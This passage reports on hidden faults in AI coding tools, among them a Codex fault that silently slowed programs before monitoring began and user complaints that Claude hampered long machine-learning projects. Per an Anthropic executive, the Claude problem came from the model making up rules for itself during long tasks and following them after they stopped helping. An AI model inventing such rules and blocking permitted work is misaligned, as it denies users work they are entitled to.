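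OpenAI's investigation missed at least one fault. From October 2025, Codex removed settings that tell other programs where to find fast maths libraries, and it did so before any monitoring software started. Some users' programs then ran at least 11 times slower, without an error message. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer John Zachary Fitch describes how he found the cause in January 2026 by running the same command inside and outside Codex. The fault did not make the model's answers worse, but the same comparison would work equally well for a fault that changed them.

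Anthropic's privacy rules restrict its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers mostly see failures that somebody noticed. Users will readily report Thai characters in an English answer, but a nurse who is told a wrong dose that looks plausible may have no reason to report it. User reports are therefore least reliable for some of the most dangerous failures.

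Users also can't tell a fault from a deliberate restriction. In November 2026, some complained that Claude was sabotaging long machine-learning projects. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied this, according to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026). He blamed excessive caution, saying that Claude makes up rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them when they no longer help. But he admitted that after the launch of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic had restricted some requests about developing language models without telling the users.

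The Russian-language report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) gives Anthropic's estimate that these restrictions affected about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic withdrew them on 10 June, after two days, and now shows a message when it blocks a request. Arbus asked users with remaining complaints to send their session identifiers so the company could investigate each case.
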